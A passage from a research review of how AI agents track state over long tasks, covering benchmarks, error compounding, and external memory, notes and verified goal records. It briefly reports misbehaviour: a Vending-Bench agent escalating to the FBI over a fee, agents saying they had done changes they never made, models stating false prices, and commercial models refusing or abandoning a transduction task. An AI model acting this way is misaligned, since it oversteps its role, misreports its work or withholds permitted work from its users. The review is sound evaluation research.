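|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 55 | 59 |
| Command R7B | 13 | 11 | 60 |
| Granite-4.0-350M | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All 18 models (of 1,080) | 342 | 550 | 950 |

Cut-off replies severely affected a few models and hardly affected the rest. If the last number in a reply counts as the answer under both limits, the longer limit added 195 correct answers, 191 of them from Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Falcon3-3B and Qwen3-4B. The other 14 models mostly gave just a number under either limit. Excluding the four models that gained most, accuracy under the strict rules would have been 38.7%, still far below the 88.0% that all 18 reached when the prompt asked for steps. GPT-4.1 mini shows the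 effect of writing steps most clearly because the limit cut off none of its replies. It solved 36 of the 60 puzzles without steps and all 60 with them.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On a separate set of 30 puzzles, under the same 16-token limit, Sonnet 4.5 scored zero with the original wording and 27 with a more casual one. Hou and colleagues conclude that a low score under the strict rules is not a fixed measure of a model's capacity, and that anyone reporting such a score should include the test conditions.

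When written steps are allowed, 12 of the 18 models get every puzzle right, so the test can no longer rank those 12. Command R7B ties with GPT-5.2, even though under the strict rules it solved 13 puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved 56.

### Do the scores track tool use?

Hou and colleagues compared their results with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models choose functions and fill in their inputs. They used the scores published on 16 December 2025 without rerunning the tests. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), the current version covers single requests and has separate categories for web tasks, memory and multi-turn conversations, and some models handle single requests almost perfectly but fail the longer conversations.

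The leaderboard also publishes an "agentic" score, which *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) divides into web search and memory. A correlation between this score and a working-memory test is therefore partly a correlation between two kinds of memory test, which makes the score a weaker stand-in for an agent's success than it might seem. Performance on the memory part also depends on more general skill with tools. A four-billion-parameter model in the same paper improved by 5.16% on the memory part after training on function calling that included no memory data.

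For the comparison, Hou and colleagues used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b, which considers every pair of models and checks whether two tests put them in the same order. It is defined as

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that both tests rank the same way, *D* the number they rank in opposite ways, *N* the number of all pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the numbers of pairs tied on each test. It runs from −1 to 1. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and if there were no ties, a value of 0.449 would mean that the two tests agreed on about 72% of them.

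| Test | Correlation with overall score (95% interval) | Correlation with agentic score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.449 (0.042 to 0.836) | 0.449 (0.066 to 0.801) |
| Steps requested | 0.633 (0.427 to 0.784) | 0.719 (0.480 to 0.868) |
| Single change | 0.716 (0.532 to 0.856) | 0.687 (0.482 to 0.845) |

All these correlations are positive, so models that do better on the puzzles tend to rank higher in tool use. With only 18 models, the intervals are too wide to show that any one test predicts tool use better than another. For example, the difference between the correlations for the strict test and single-change arithmetic could be anywhere from 0.661 in favor of arithmetic to 0.094 in favor of the strict test.

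Cut-off replies probably explain much of the strict test's lower figure, since they put strong models such as Sonnet 4.5 near the bottom. Without Anthropic's three models, the strict test and plain arithmetic predicted the overall score about equally well, but there was still no sign that tracking changes predicted anything extra. The strict test was not clearly the better predictor in any of the leaderboard's 15 subcategories.

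In the version with written steps, twelve models tied at the perfect score of 60, which makes 66 tied pairs. Each of the other 87 pairs includes at least one of the six models that scored lower, none of which has more than about eight billion parameters. The correlation of 0.633 therefore reflects how these small models compare with each other and with the rest. It gives no information about whether GPT-5.2 would make a more reliable agent than Command R7B.

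### Why the correlation doesn't identify a cause

The most informative scores in this comparison come from single-change arithmetic puzzles, which require almost no tracking. Eight of the 18 models solved all 90 puzzles, yet these scores correlated with tool use at least as closely as the tracking scores did. This is probably because the models differed enormously in general strength. They ranged from a model with 350 million parameters to the leading commercial models of 2025, so almost any sensible test would place the weak ones at the bottom, as would a tool-use leaderboard.

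Other evidence also suggests that tracking and tool-use scores may go together only because both rise with a model's general strength. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The main pattern in Hou and colleagues' CogBattery results followed model size.

The strict test is better suited to the narrower purpose of measuring how many changes a model can combine at once, from text it can see, before it writes anything down. An agent does something similar when it puts a value, such as an account's new balance, straight into a command without first working it out in writing. GPT-4.1 mini would be a poor choice for that, since it got 40% of these short puzzles wrong. GPT-4.1 mini and most of the other models have no trouble with the same puzzles if the scaffold lets them work in writing.

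That reassurance covers only short sequences, and an agent may have to make hundreds of updates. Hou and colleagues asked for written steps on puzzles with three to seven changes, but tested longer puzzles, with 10 to 100 changes, only under the strict rules.

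## Why agents fail more on longer tasks

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that three different causes produce the same decline, so the decline alone does not show that poor memory is to blame.

Suppose an agent has to check 300 invoices against a company's orders. Even if the last invoice is no harder than the first, the agent has 300 chances to make a mistake. A large batch is also more likely to include difficult cases, such as an invoice in a foreign currency with a disputed discount. Finally, earlier work can make later work harder. By invoice 250, the prompt may be full of old invoices and earlier mistakes, or the agent may have entered a wrong balance at invoice 40 that makes every later balance wrong.

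External memory can't reduce the number of steps in a task. It helps with the ordinary compounding of errors only if it makes each step more reliable, or if a saved checkpoint lets the agent redo one failed step instead of starting over.

External memory also does little for steps that are hard for reasons other than memory. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models a table of rules for moving between named states, such as going from "cat" to "desk" on the action "red". The models then received one action at a time and had to report the new state. With 40 states and two possible actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed on track through all 50 steps. With two states and 40 actions, it did so only about half the time, although both tables had 80 rules and it now had only two states to keep track of. The researchers suspect that the model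 had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones, and a note of the current state would not have helped much with that.

External memory looks most promising for failures caused by an agent's history, because a scaffold can move old details to a file and give the model a short, clean prompt. But that history also includes the agent's changes to files and databases, which a clean prompt does not undo.

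### How a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes

In the running-total task designed by Sinha and colleagues, every step is equally hard. The model is given the plan and all the numbers, so a failure can't come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on, even in models that almost never got the first turn wrong. It would have stayed level if errors had only compounded at a constant rate.

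The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect under the same conditions.

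Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, including in those very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text. A conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why increasing model size did not fix the problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related effect within single long answers, which was stronger in larger models.

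The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the previous answers in the conversation were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, which makes them less likely to continue a pattern. The test setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and their new reasoning did not refer back to old answers.

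Writing out their steps let models solve most of the short puzzles in Hou and colleagues' test, but it didn't stop Gemma 3 models from doing worse when the history contained more errors. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. The researchers looked for the longest list of numbers that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four reasoning models, so they mainly show how much reasoning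 helped at the time.

In the test most relevant to external memory, reported in the paper's appendix, Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt of Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The scaffold improved the model's work just by hiding old mistakes. This works for a running total because each new total depends only on the last one. In tasks that need older values, the scaffold would have to store them somewhere.

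Trimming the history also can't correct an error in the value that the model carries forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number a list of records with reasoning turned off. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a program stated the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps. The program's count came from outside the model and was always right, but the model's own notes might be wrong.

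Serval also found that inserting irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs but had little or no visible effect on the small sums the model was doing at the same time. A scaffold that fills the prompt with loosely related notes could therefore itself cause errors.

### Do agents behave the same way?

Keeping a running total is much simpler than an agent's usual work, which also involves feedback from tools. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea.

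*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence from agents built on six small models. Once a failed tool call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to make exactly the same call. They made it in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call being in the transcript, whatever the error message said. Removing failed calls from the prompt might help such agents, but it would also remove the information that those calls had failed.

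Wrong answers earlier in a conversation can affect stronger models too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spatial reasoning problems, with and without two wrong answers in its earlier turns. The model's success rate on each problem in a clean conversation correlated only moderately (0.52) with its success rate after the wrong answers. A test that always starts from a clean prompt may therefore miss part of what determines whether an agent succeeds late in a task.

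Agents also recover from many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run and found that agents recovered on their own from 56.8% of the later ones. When the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, they recovered from 76.0%. Seeing a past mistake and its repair may help the model, so deleting both from its history could hurt its performance.

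### Losing the place in a long document

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) describes Long-Transduction, a test NVIDIA researchers designed to isolate a loop common in office work. The model reads a record, changes it and writes out the result, then moves on to the next. Depending on the version, it solves short sums, sorts a few identifiers, replaces codes with words or rearranges a table. The model has to produce the entire output in one reply, which can contain thousands of records.

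The researchers measured the share of records that were exactly right. Averaged over seven models, this share fell by 62.8% in relative terms as the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It would have stayed level if the risk of error per record were the same in longer documents. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. At the longest setting, it got every record right in 41 of 240 documents, and no other model did so in more than 11.

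The work itself was often well within the models' ability. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash still got 96% of the arithmetic records right, and Qwen3.5 122B got 95%. On sorting, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers because they had lost track of which record they were on.

Removing the number from each record in the longest documents lowered accuracy by 16.2% on arithmetic, 64.3% on sorting and 66.4% on replacing codes. Models did better with shuffled, numbered records that they had to put back in order than with unnumbered records already in order. Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Without numbers, the scoring program matches outputs to records by position, so one skipped record can make all the following ones count as wrong. But the same problem arises in real work if a later program reads the output line by line.

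Willette and colleagues advise developers to give records stable numbers, save the output in chunks and split the work into small units. These are all forms of offloading. For example, the model can read its place from a record's number instead of remembering it, and saving the output in chunks limits how far an error can spread. The researchers did not test how much of the loss these measures would prevent in an agent.

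The test covered only open-weight models, because commercial models often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification in trial runs. The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever they could, and the models had no tools. An agent with tools could do most of these tasks by writing a short program, which would not lose its place. The results apply more directly to steps that need judgment, such as classifying 2,000 customer complaints, where the model has to process every record itself.

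### Comparing a long run with its parts

Peng and colleagues propose a way to check whether a long task is harder than its parts would suggest. Evaluators first divide the task into stages, each with a clear test of success. They start the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint, with the earlier stages already complete, and measure its success rate there. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task. They then have the agent do the task from beginning to end and compare. If *qᵢ* is the success rate at stage *i*, the horizon residual is

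$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}, \qquad P_{\text{expected}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean compounding explains the whole decline. A negative residual would mean the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it learns from earlier stages or goes back to fix mistakes.

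Splitting the residual by stage can also show where the shortfall appears. If *rᵢ* is the success rate at stage *i* of the full run, counting only runs that passed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of ln(*qᵢ*/*rᵢ*) over all stages. If the four repairs contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the largest shortfall would be at the third. The cause might still be earlier, such as a first repair that passed its tests but left a hidden fault.

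The agent has the same model, prompts, tools, memory and scaffold in the separate stages as in the full run, so the residual describes the deployed system and does not isolate the limits of the bare model. An agent could have a residual near zero because its notes protect it from a long history that would confuse the model alone. A weak agent could also have a residual near zero because its failure rate on single stages explains its failure rate on the full task. To learn what notes contribute, evaluators would have to measure the stages and the full run both with and without notes.

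Estimating the residual reliably takes many runs. Even with 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the full task, Peng and colleagues' approximation for independent runs puts the residual in the example between about 0.5 and 2.3, so the agent could be doing from 1.7 to 10 times worse than expected. Part of a positive residual could also come from advantages the agent gets by starting at checkpoints. Starting at "update the database" gives it information that it would otherwise have to work out, and the separate stages may together allow more time than the full run.

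### Errors that stay in the files

Software projects suit this kind of comparison because researchers can restore the code to any earlier state. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 series of real bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in each series involve overlapping code. Seven models worked on them in the same basic scaffold, with three ways of managing the context. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code with the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, it kept its own earlier repairs, correct or not, but began a new conversation for each bug.

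Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own code. The table gives the percentage fixed at each position in the three-bug series for some of the models.

| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
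| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Correct | 50.2 | 61.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Agent's own | 50.5 | 32.0 | 21.6 |

The later bugs were no harder than the first, since agents that started from correct code fixed them slightly more often than the first bug. Long conversations can't explain the drop either, because agents started a new conversation for each bug. When Jin and colleagues had agents continue the same conversation from one bug to the next, the average was almost the same, at 36.9%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

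The problem was in the code the agents had already edited. In the simplest version of the scaffold, agents working from their own earlier repairs failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of those cases, the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since agents' results vary from run to run. Where the researchers could trace a failure to a particular file, the earlier repair had usually changed too little. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later repair then failed its tests even though the agent had made the right change.

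The published figures give a rough estimate of the horizon residual. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the series when they started each bug from correct code, which serves as the expected rate. They fixed every bug in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. The residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or only about 0.16, even though the share of individual bugs fixed fell by more than a third.

These results are compatible because a complete series requires every repair to succeed, and a successful repair seems to have left the code good enough for the next one. Agents working on their own code fixed the third bug in about 22 of every 100 series, and in roughly 17 of those 22 they had also fixed the first two. They seldom fixed the third bug after an earlier repair had failed. The tests may exaggerate this pattern, because tests for a later bug can depend on code that an earlier repair should have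 added. The tests may also require details of the developers' solution that no agent could have guessed.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) also found a large drop in longer projects. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, such as adding a feature. Agents either did each milestone separately, starting from the project's original code, or worked through them all continuously, building on their own code. The score combines how much of the new behavior works with how well the agent avoids breaking what worked before, and it is low if either is poor. Agents scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

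The agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate, even late in a project, so they did not seem to lose their ability to program. But they also broke existing features and did not repair them fast enough. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.6, a growing share of failures was inherited from earlier milestones. The score may magnify such errors, because each milestone has on average about 6,200 tests of existing behavior and only 17 of new behavior. A single fault that stops the program from building can make thousands of tests fail at once.

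Context overflow is unlikely to explain why agents fail more on longer tasks. In a run that Deng and colleagues examined, the scaffold repeatedly removed old tool outputs and summarized the conversation, and the context window never overflowed. The history even helped for a while. Partway through a project, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they started from scratch, apparently because they already knew the code. Late in the project they needed more, as they spent time on accumulated errors.

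Clearing or summarizing the prompt doesn't fix faulty code or a wrong entry in a notes file, such as the wrong total in the expense file. Offloading can therefore make an error last longer than it would in a conversation, where trimming the history might remove it.

Correcting a mistake in an agent's history can even lower performance if the mistake itself remains. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, at 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers checked up to three of the entries that still needed a correct value. The new model got 50% of them right with the original history, but only 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value being saved and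 left the wrong value in the plan.

When the mistake was left visible, adding a note that identified it and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. Most of the gain was on the entry the note corrected, so the note helped mainly by supplying the answer. An agent writing its own notes would first have to notice the error.

In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database update went through and whether a message reported that it had. When the update had gone through, models completed 49% of tasks after a success message and 38% after a failure message. When it had not, they completed 28% after a success message and 45% after a failure message. A handoff note or summary therefore needs to match the current state of the files, which the transcript alone may not show. The transcript may also not show that a saved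 value is wrong. In 393 of the 1,074 planning runs that agents declared finished, the final state still contained a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed as saved.

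## Experiments that give agents notes or a tracked state

Pakhomov and colleagues wrote the helpful note themselves and put the correct value in it, but agents usually have to write their own notes. Khanal and colleagues tested whether agents do better on long tasks when writing their own notes, and none of the ten models improved.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

The 396 tasks cover programming, web research and document processing. They are split evenly into four groups by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The plain scaffold ran the basic agent loop. The memory scaffold also kept the model's own short notes in the prompt, alongside the conversation so far.

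The model decided what to write in its notes, and nothing checked them. It could add notes but not correct or delete them, so an outdated note would stay in the prompt next to a newer one.

The score is the share of a task's parts that the agent completed, weighted by importance. For example, in a task about slow database queries, finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. The table gives average scores on tasks that would take a person more than 30 minutes.

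| Model | Label in the paper | Change | With notes | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | hurts | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | hurts | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 30B | hurts | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo | hurts | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | hurts | −0.03 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | hurts | −0.03 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | neutral | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
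| Llama 3.1 8B | neutral | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B | neutral | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | neutral | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The count of six models hurt and four unaffected depends on arbitrary labels, since a loss of 0.03 counts as "hurts" for two models and "neutral" for a third. The paper gives no uncertainty ranges for these changes. Its ranges for success rates within one length category are roughly 4 to 10 percentage points either way, so several of the smaller losses could easily be due to chance.

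An earlier trial with 19 tasks also suggests that the results for individual models are unstable. With notes, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 and Qwen3 32B lost 0.09 on the longer tasks in that trial, while Mistral Nemo gained 0.05. In the full study, Llama and Qwen3 lost almost nothing and Mistral Nemo lost 0.06. Still, none of the ten models gained in the full study, and some should have by luck if notes made no difference. The average loss was about 0.05, or 0.03 without the two largest losses, so notes are more likely to do slight harm overall than to help.

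Khanal and colleagues say that keeping notes did harm because writing a note used up one of the agent's limited steps and the growing collection made every later prompt longer. They did not vary either factor to test this explanation. They also say that the harm was mainly to models of middling ability, but the largest loss was for Kimi K2.5, which they elsewhere place among the three strongest.

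These results are a good reason not to add a simple scratchpad by default. They are much weaker evidence about whether external memory can make up for a model's limited storage, because the model still had the conversation in its prompt and had little need for notes.

### Notes written and never read

Agents had a greater need for notes in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent ran a simulated vending machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. It emailed suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and told a second agent when to refill the machine. A run could last 2,000 messages, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labeled values and a searchable database.

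Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet's worst result was $476. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day to the scratchpad but never read the summaries back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason.

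Most failures began with a mistake about the current situation. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they could come later in the day. A note of the delivery date would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent already knew the date. It then tried to refill the machine and failed. It could have waited or checked the stock again, but it often tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

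Backlund and Petersson also examined whether failures began when the context window filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the visible history reached its 30,000-token limit. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after reaching the limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. The correlation between the two dates was 0.167, and they concluded that longer input could not be the sole cause of the decline. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window, although results varied widely between runs.

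The correlation is weak only because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the same published figures give a correlation of about 0.81. Even this would not show that full context windows cause failure, because an agent that does little each simulated day takes more days to fill its window and probably more days to start failing.

A long delay does not rule out forgetting either. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent could fail weeks later because it had lost information it needed. The paper's abstract suggests that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns, but this comparison cannot establish that. The delivery mistakes are better evidence for this, because the window usually held several weeks of history and the supplier's email was probably still in it.

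Newer agents do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The strongest models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5.

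The models and the note tools changed together, so we can't tell from these results how much the notes contributed. Models still make some memory errors. Andon Labs says they misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. Poor bargaining and pricing may explain much of the gap between that estimate and what agents earn, since the best agents no longer stop working partway through.

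### A list of goals that changes only with evidence

A record kept by the scaffold produced a far larger gain than any of these notes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tested such a record on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, also with simulated customers. An attempt fails if the agent and the customer agree on a change but the agent never makes it in the database.

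The record lists the conversation's goals, each marked pending, done or blocked, with space for supporting evidence. After every action, the scaffold drafts an update to the list. A checker, a rule defining what would complete a particular goal, compares the draft with what the tool or database returned. Fixed code then accepts only the changes that this result supports. The record is "verified" in the sense that the model's claim to have completed a goal is not enough to mark it done.

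In one conversation, a customer wanted to return two skateboards and a smart watch and exchange an e-reader for another version. Without the record, the agent said it would take care of everything, then did neither. With the record, both goals stayed pending until the shop's system issued matching receipts.

A receipt proves that an action took place, but the action may still be wrong. In another conversation, the agent entered an item's own number as its replacement, and the tool confirmed the pointless exchange. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar weakness in planning runs, where the values that tools confirmed saving were wrong.

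Yu and colleagues compared the record with a store of skills, which are instructions for recurring jobs that another agent wrote based on past failures. They removed the record, the skills or both from the finished system and kept the model (Doubao 2.0 Pro), tools, tasks and simulated customer the same. They ran each of the 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks four times.

| Supplied by the scaffold | Retail success (%) | Change in points (95% interval) | Airline success (%) |
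|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.1 | | 75.5 |
| Skills only | 60.1 | +2.0 (−4.0 to 7.9) | 77.0 |
| Checked record only | 82.0 | +23.9 (17.5 to 30.3) | 79.5 |
| Both | 83.6 | +25.4 (18.4 to 32.5) | 84.0 |

None of the airline differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The retail gain is large, and it fairly clearly came from agents acting more often on information they had already found. With or without the record, agents carried out about 90% or more of the lookups a task required. But when a conversation called for a database change, the plain agent made none of the required changes 42% of the time, compared with 16% for the agent with the full system.

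The record was tailored to the retail tasks. An agent built on Claude Code read failed conversations from 16 of them and could revise the skills, the format of the record, the checkers and the rules for when to supply a skill. Yu and colleagues used 12 more tasks to screen the revisions. Those 28 tasks are among the 114 in the table, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. On the other 86, eight of nine revised versions of the full system beat the unrevised one by 9.0 to 17.4 points. On four other models, the unrevised system did not beat the plain agent by more than the margin of error. The benefit seems to require knowing in advance how agents tend to fail at this kind of job.

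A round of revisions that changed only the skills gained 11.9 points on the 86 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of skills in the table. Timing may partly explain this. Success was 65.6% when the scaffold put every skill in the prompt at every turn and let the model choose, and 83.6% when it supplied only the matching skill, just as the agent was about to change the database.

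The full system also helped other models, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5's score on the retail tasks rose from 72.4% to 87.9%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose only from 73.5% to 78.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. A record of unfinished goals helps most when a model fails by leaving things undone, and models with similar scores may fail for different reasons. Each model also played the customer in its own conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

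### Reminders from a second model

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the name "behavioral state decay" for failures in which information stops influencing an agent's decisions, even though it may still be in the prompt. An agent might note a requirement early on and violate it later while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. The term also fits the retail agents that looked everything up but made no changes. It describes a pattern in agents' behavior and does not explain what goes wrong inside the model.

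The remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which works alongside the acting model. At every step, it reads the task, the last eight messages and its own bank of notes. It can save facts about the task and the results of attempts, delete old entries, and update a private summary of progress. It then either sends the acting model a short reminder or sends nothing. Each reminder appears only in the next prompt, so reminders do not pile up.

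In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold membership and asked for compensation, but the airline's records showed a regular member. The agent paid when it had no memory, but with memory it was reminded to rely on the records before it made that mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9% when Claude Opus 4.6 served as its memory agent. On τ²-bench, its score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%, with gains of about 10 points in the airline and retail tasks and 2.6 in telecom. Each task was attempted only once, and the results have no uncertainty ranges. The Terminal-Bench gain was seven more tasks out of 85. For comparison, when Yu and colleagues reran an identical system on 86 tasks with four attempts each, the difference between runs had an uncertainty of about 7 points either way.

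Adding a memory agent can also lower performance. When Wu and colleagues paired a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with an untrained 27-billion-parameter memory agent, the average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After the memory agent was trained on examples and then by trial and error, the score rose to 0.734. These changes are small, but they are consistent with the idea that keeping notes for another model is a separate skill. The trained memory agent still sometimes stated guesses too confidently and repeated information the acting model already had.

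### Who writes the record and when the model reads it

These experiments used different models and tasks, so their gains are not directly comparable. Other differences in design could explain much of the disagreement among their results.

| Design | Who writes the record | What checks it | When the acting model reads it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for ten open models | The acting model | Nothing | At every step | Steps spent writing, and ever longer prompts |
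| Vending-Bench notes | The acting model | Nothing | When it chooses to look | Calls to write and read notes |
| List of goals | The scaffold | Results from tools | As the scaffold presents it during the conversation | About 25% more tokens per conversation |
| Reminders | A second model | That model's own judgment | When the second model sends one | A second model running at every step |

Putting notes in the prompt at every step does not necessarily hurt performance. When Wu and colleagues did this with the whole bank of notes that Opus 4.6 had written, Sonnet 4.5's success on τ²-bench rose from 55.0% to 58.6%. Khanal and colleagues also showed every note at every step and found no gain, but their acting models wrote the notes themselves. The difference may be due to Opus 4.6 writing better notes, though the τ²-bench gain of ten tasks out of 278 could also be chance.

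The length of the added text probably matters too. A scratchpad grows with every note, while a list of goals grows only when the customer asks for something new. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the record added only 473 tokens to the first prompt. Putting the whole skill library in the prompt added about 3,100 tokens, and the agent did much worse than when it received one skill at a time.

The goals on the list were also easier to check than those in many other jobs. A shop's system issues a receipt for a return, so a program can tell whether the return has happened. No receipt shows that a market survey is balanced or that a bug has been diagnosed correctly, so a model would have to judge whether those goals were complete, and the record would depend on that model's ability.

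This fits the moderate version of the decoupling claim. Many of the acting model's failures came from having to keep track of unfinished goals, and moving the list of those goals into the scaffold relieved it of that task. When a model keeps the record, the demand shifts to that model, which has to judge what to write and when to bring it up.

### Separating memory from extra checking and computation

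The 23.9 points for the checked record do not measure memory alone. Four mechanisms maintain the record, and some of them check the agent's work or keep it from stopping too soon. Yu and colleagues removed these one at a time from the full system:

- The status board presents the list of goals to the model. Removing it cost 17.3 points on retail tasks and had no measurable effect on airline tasks.
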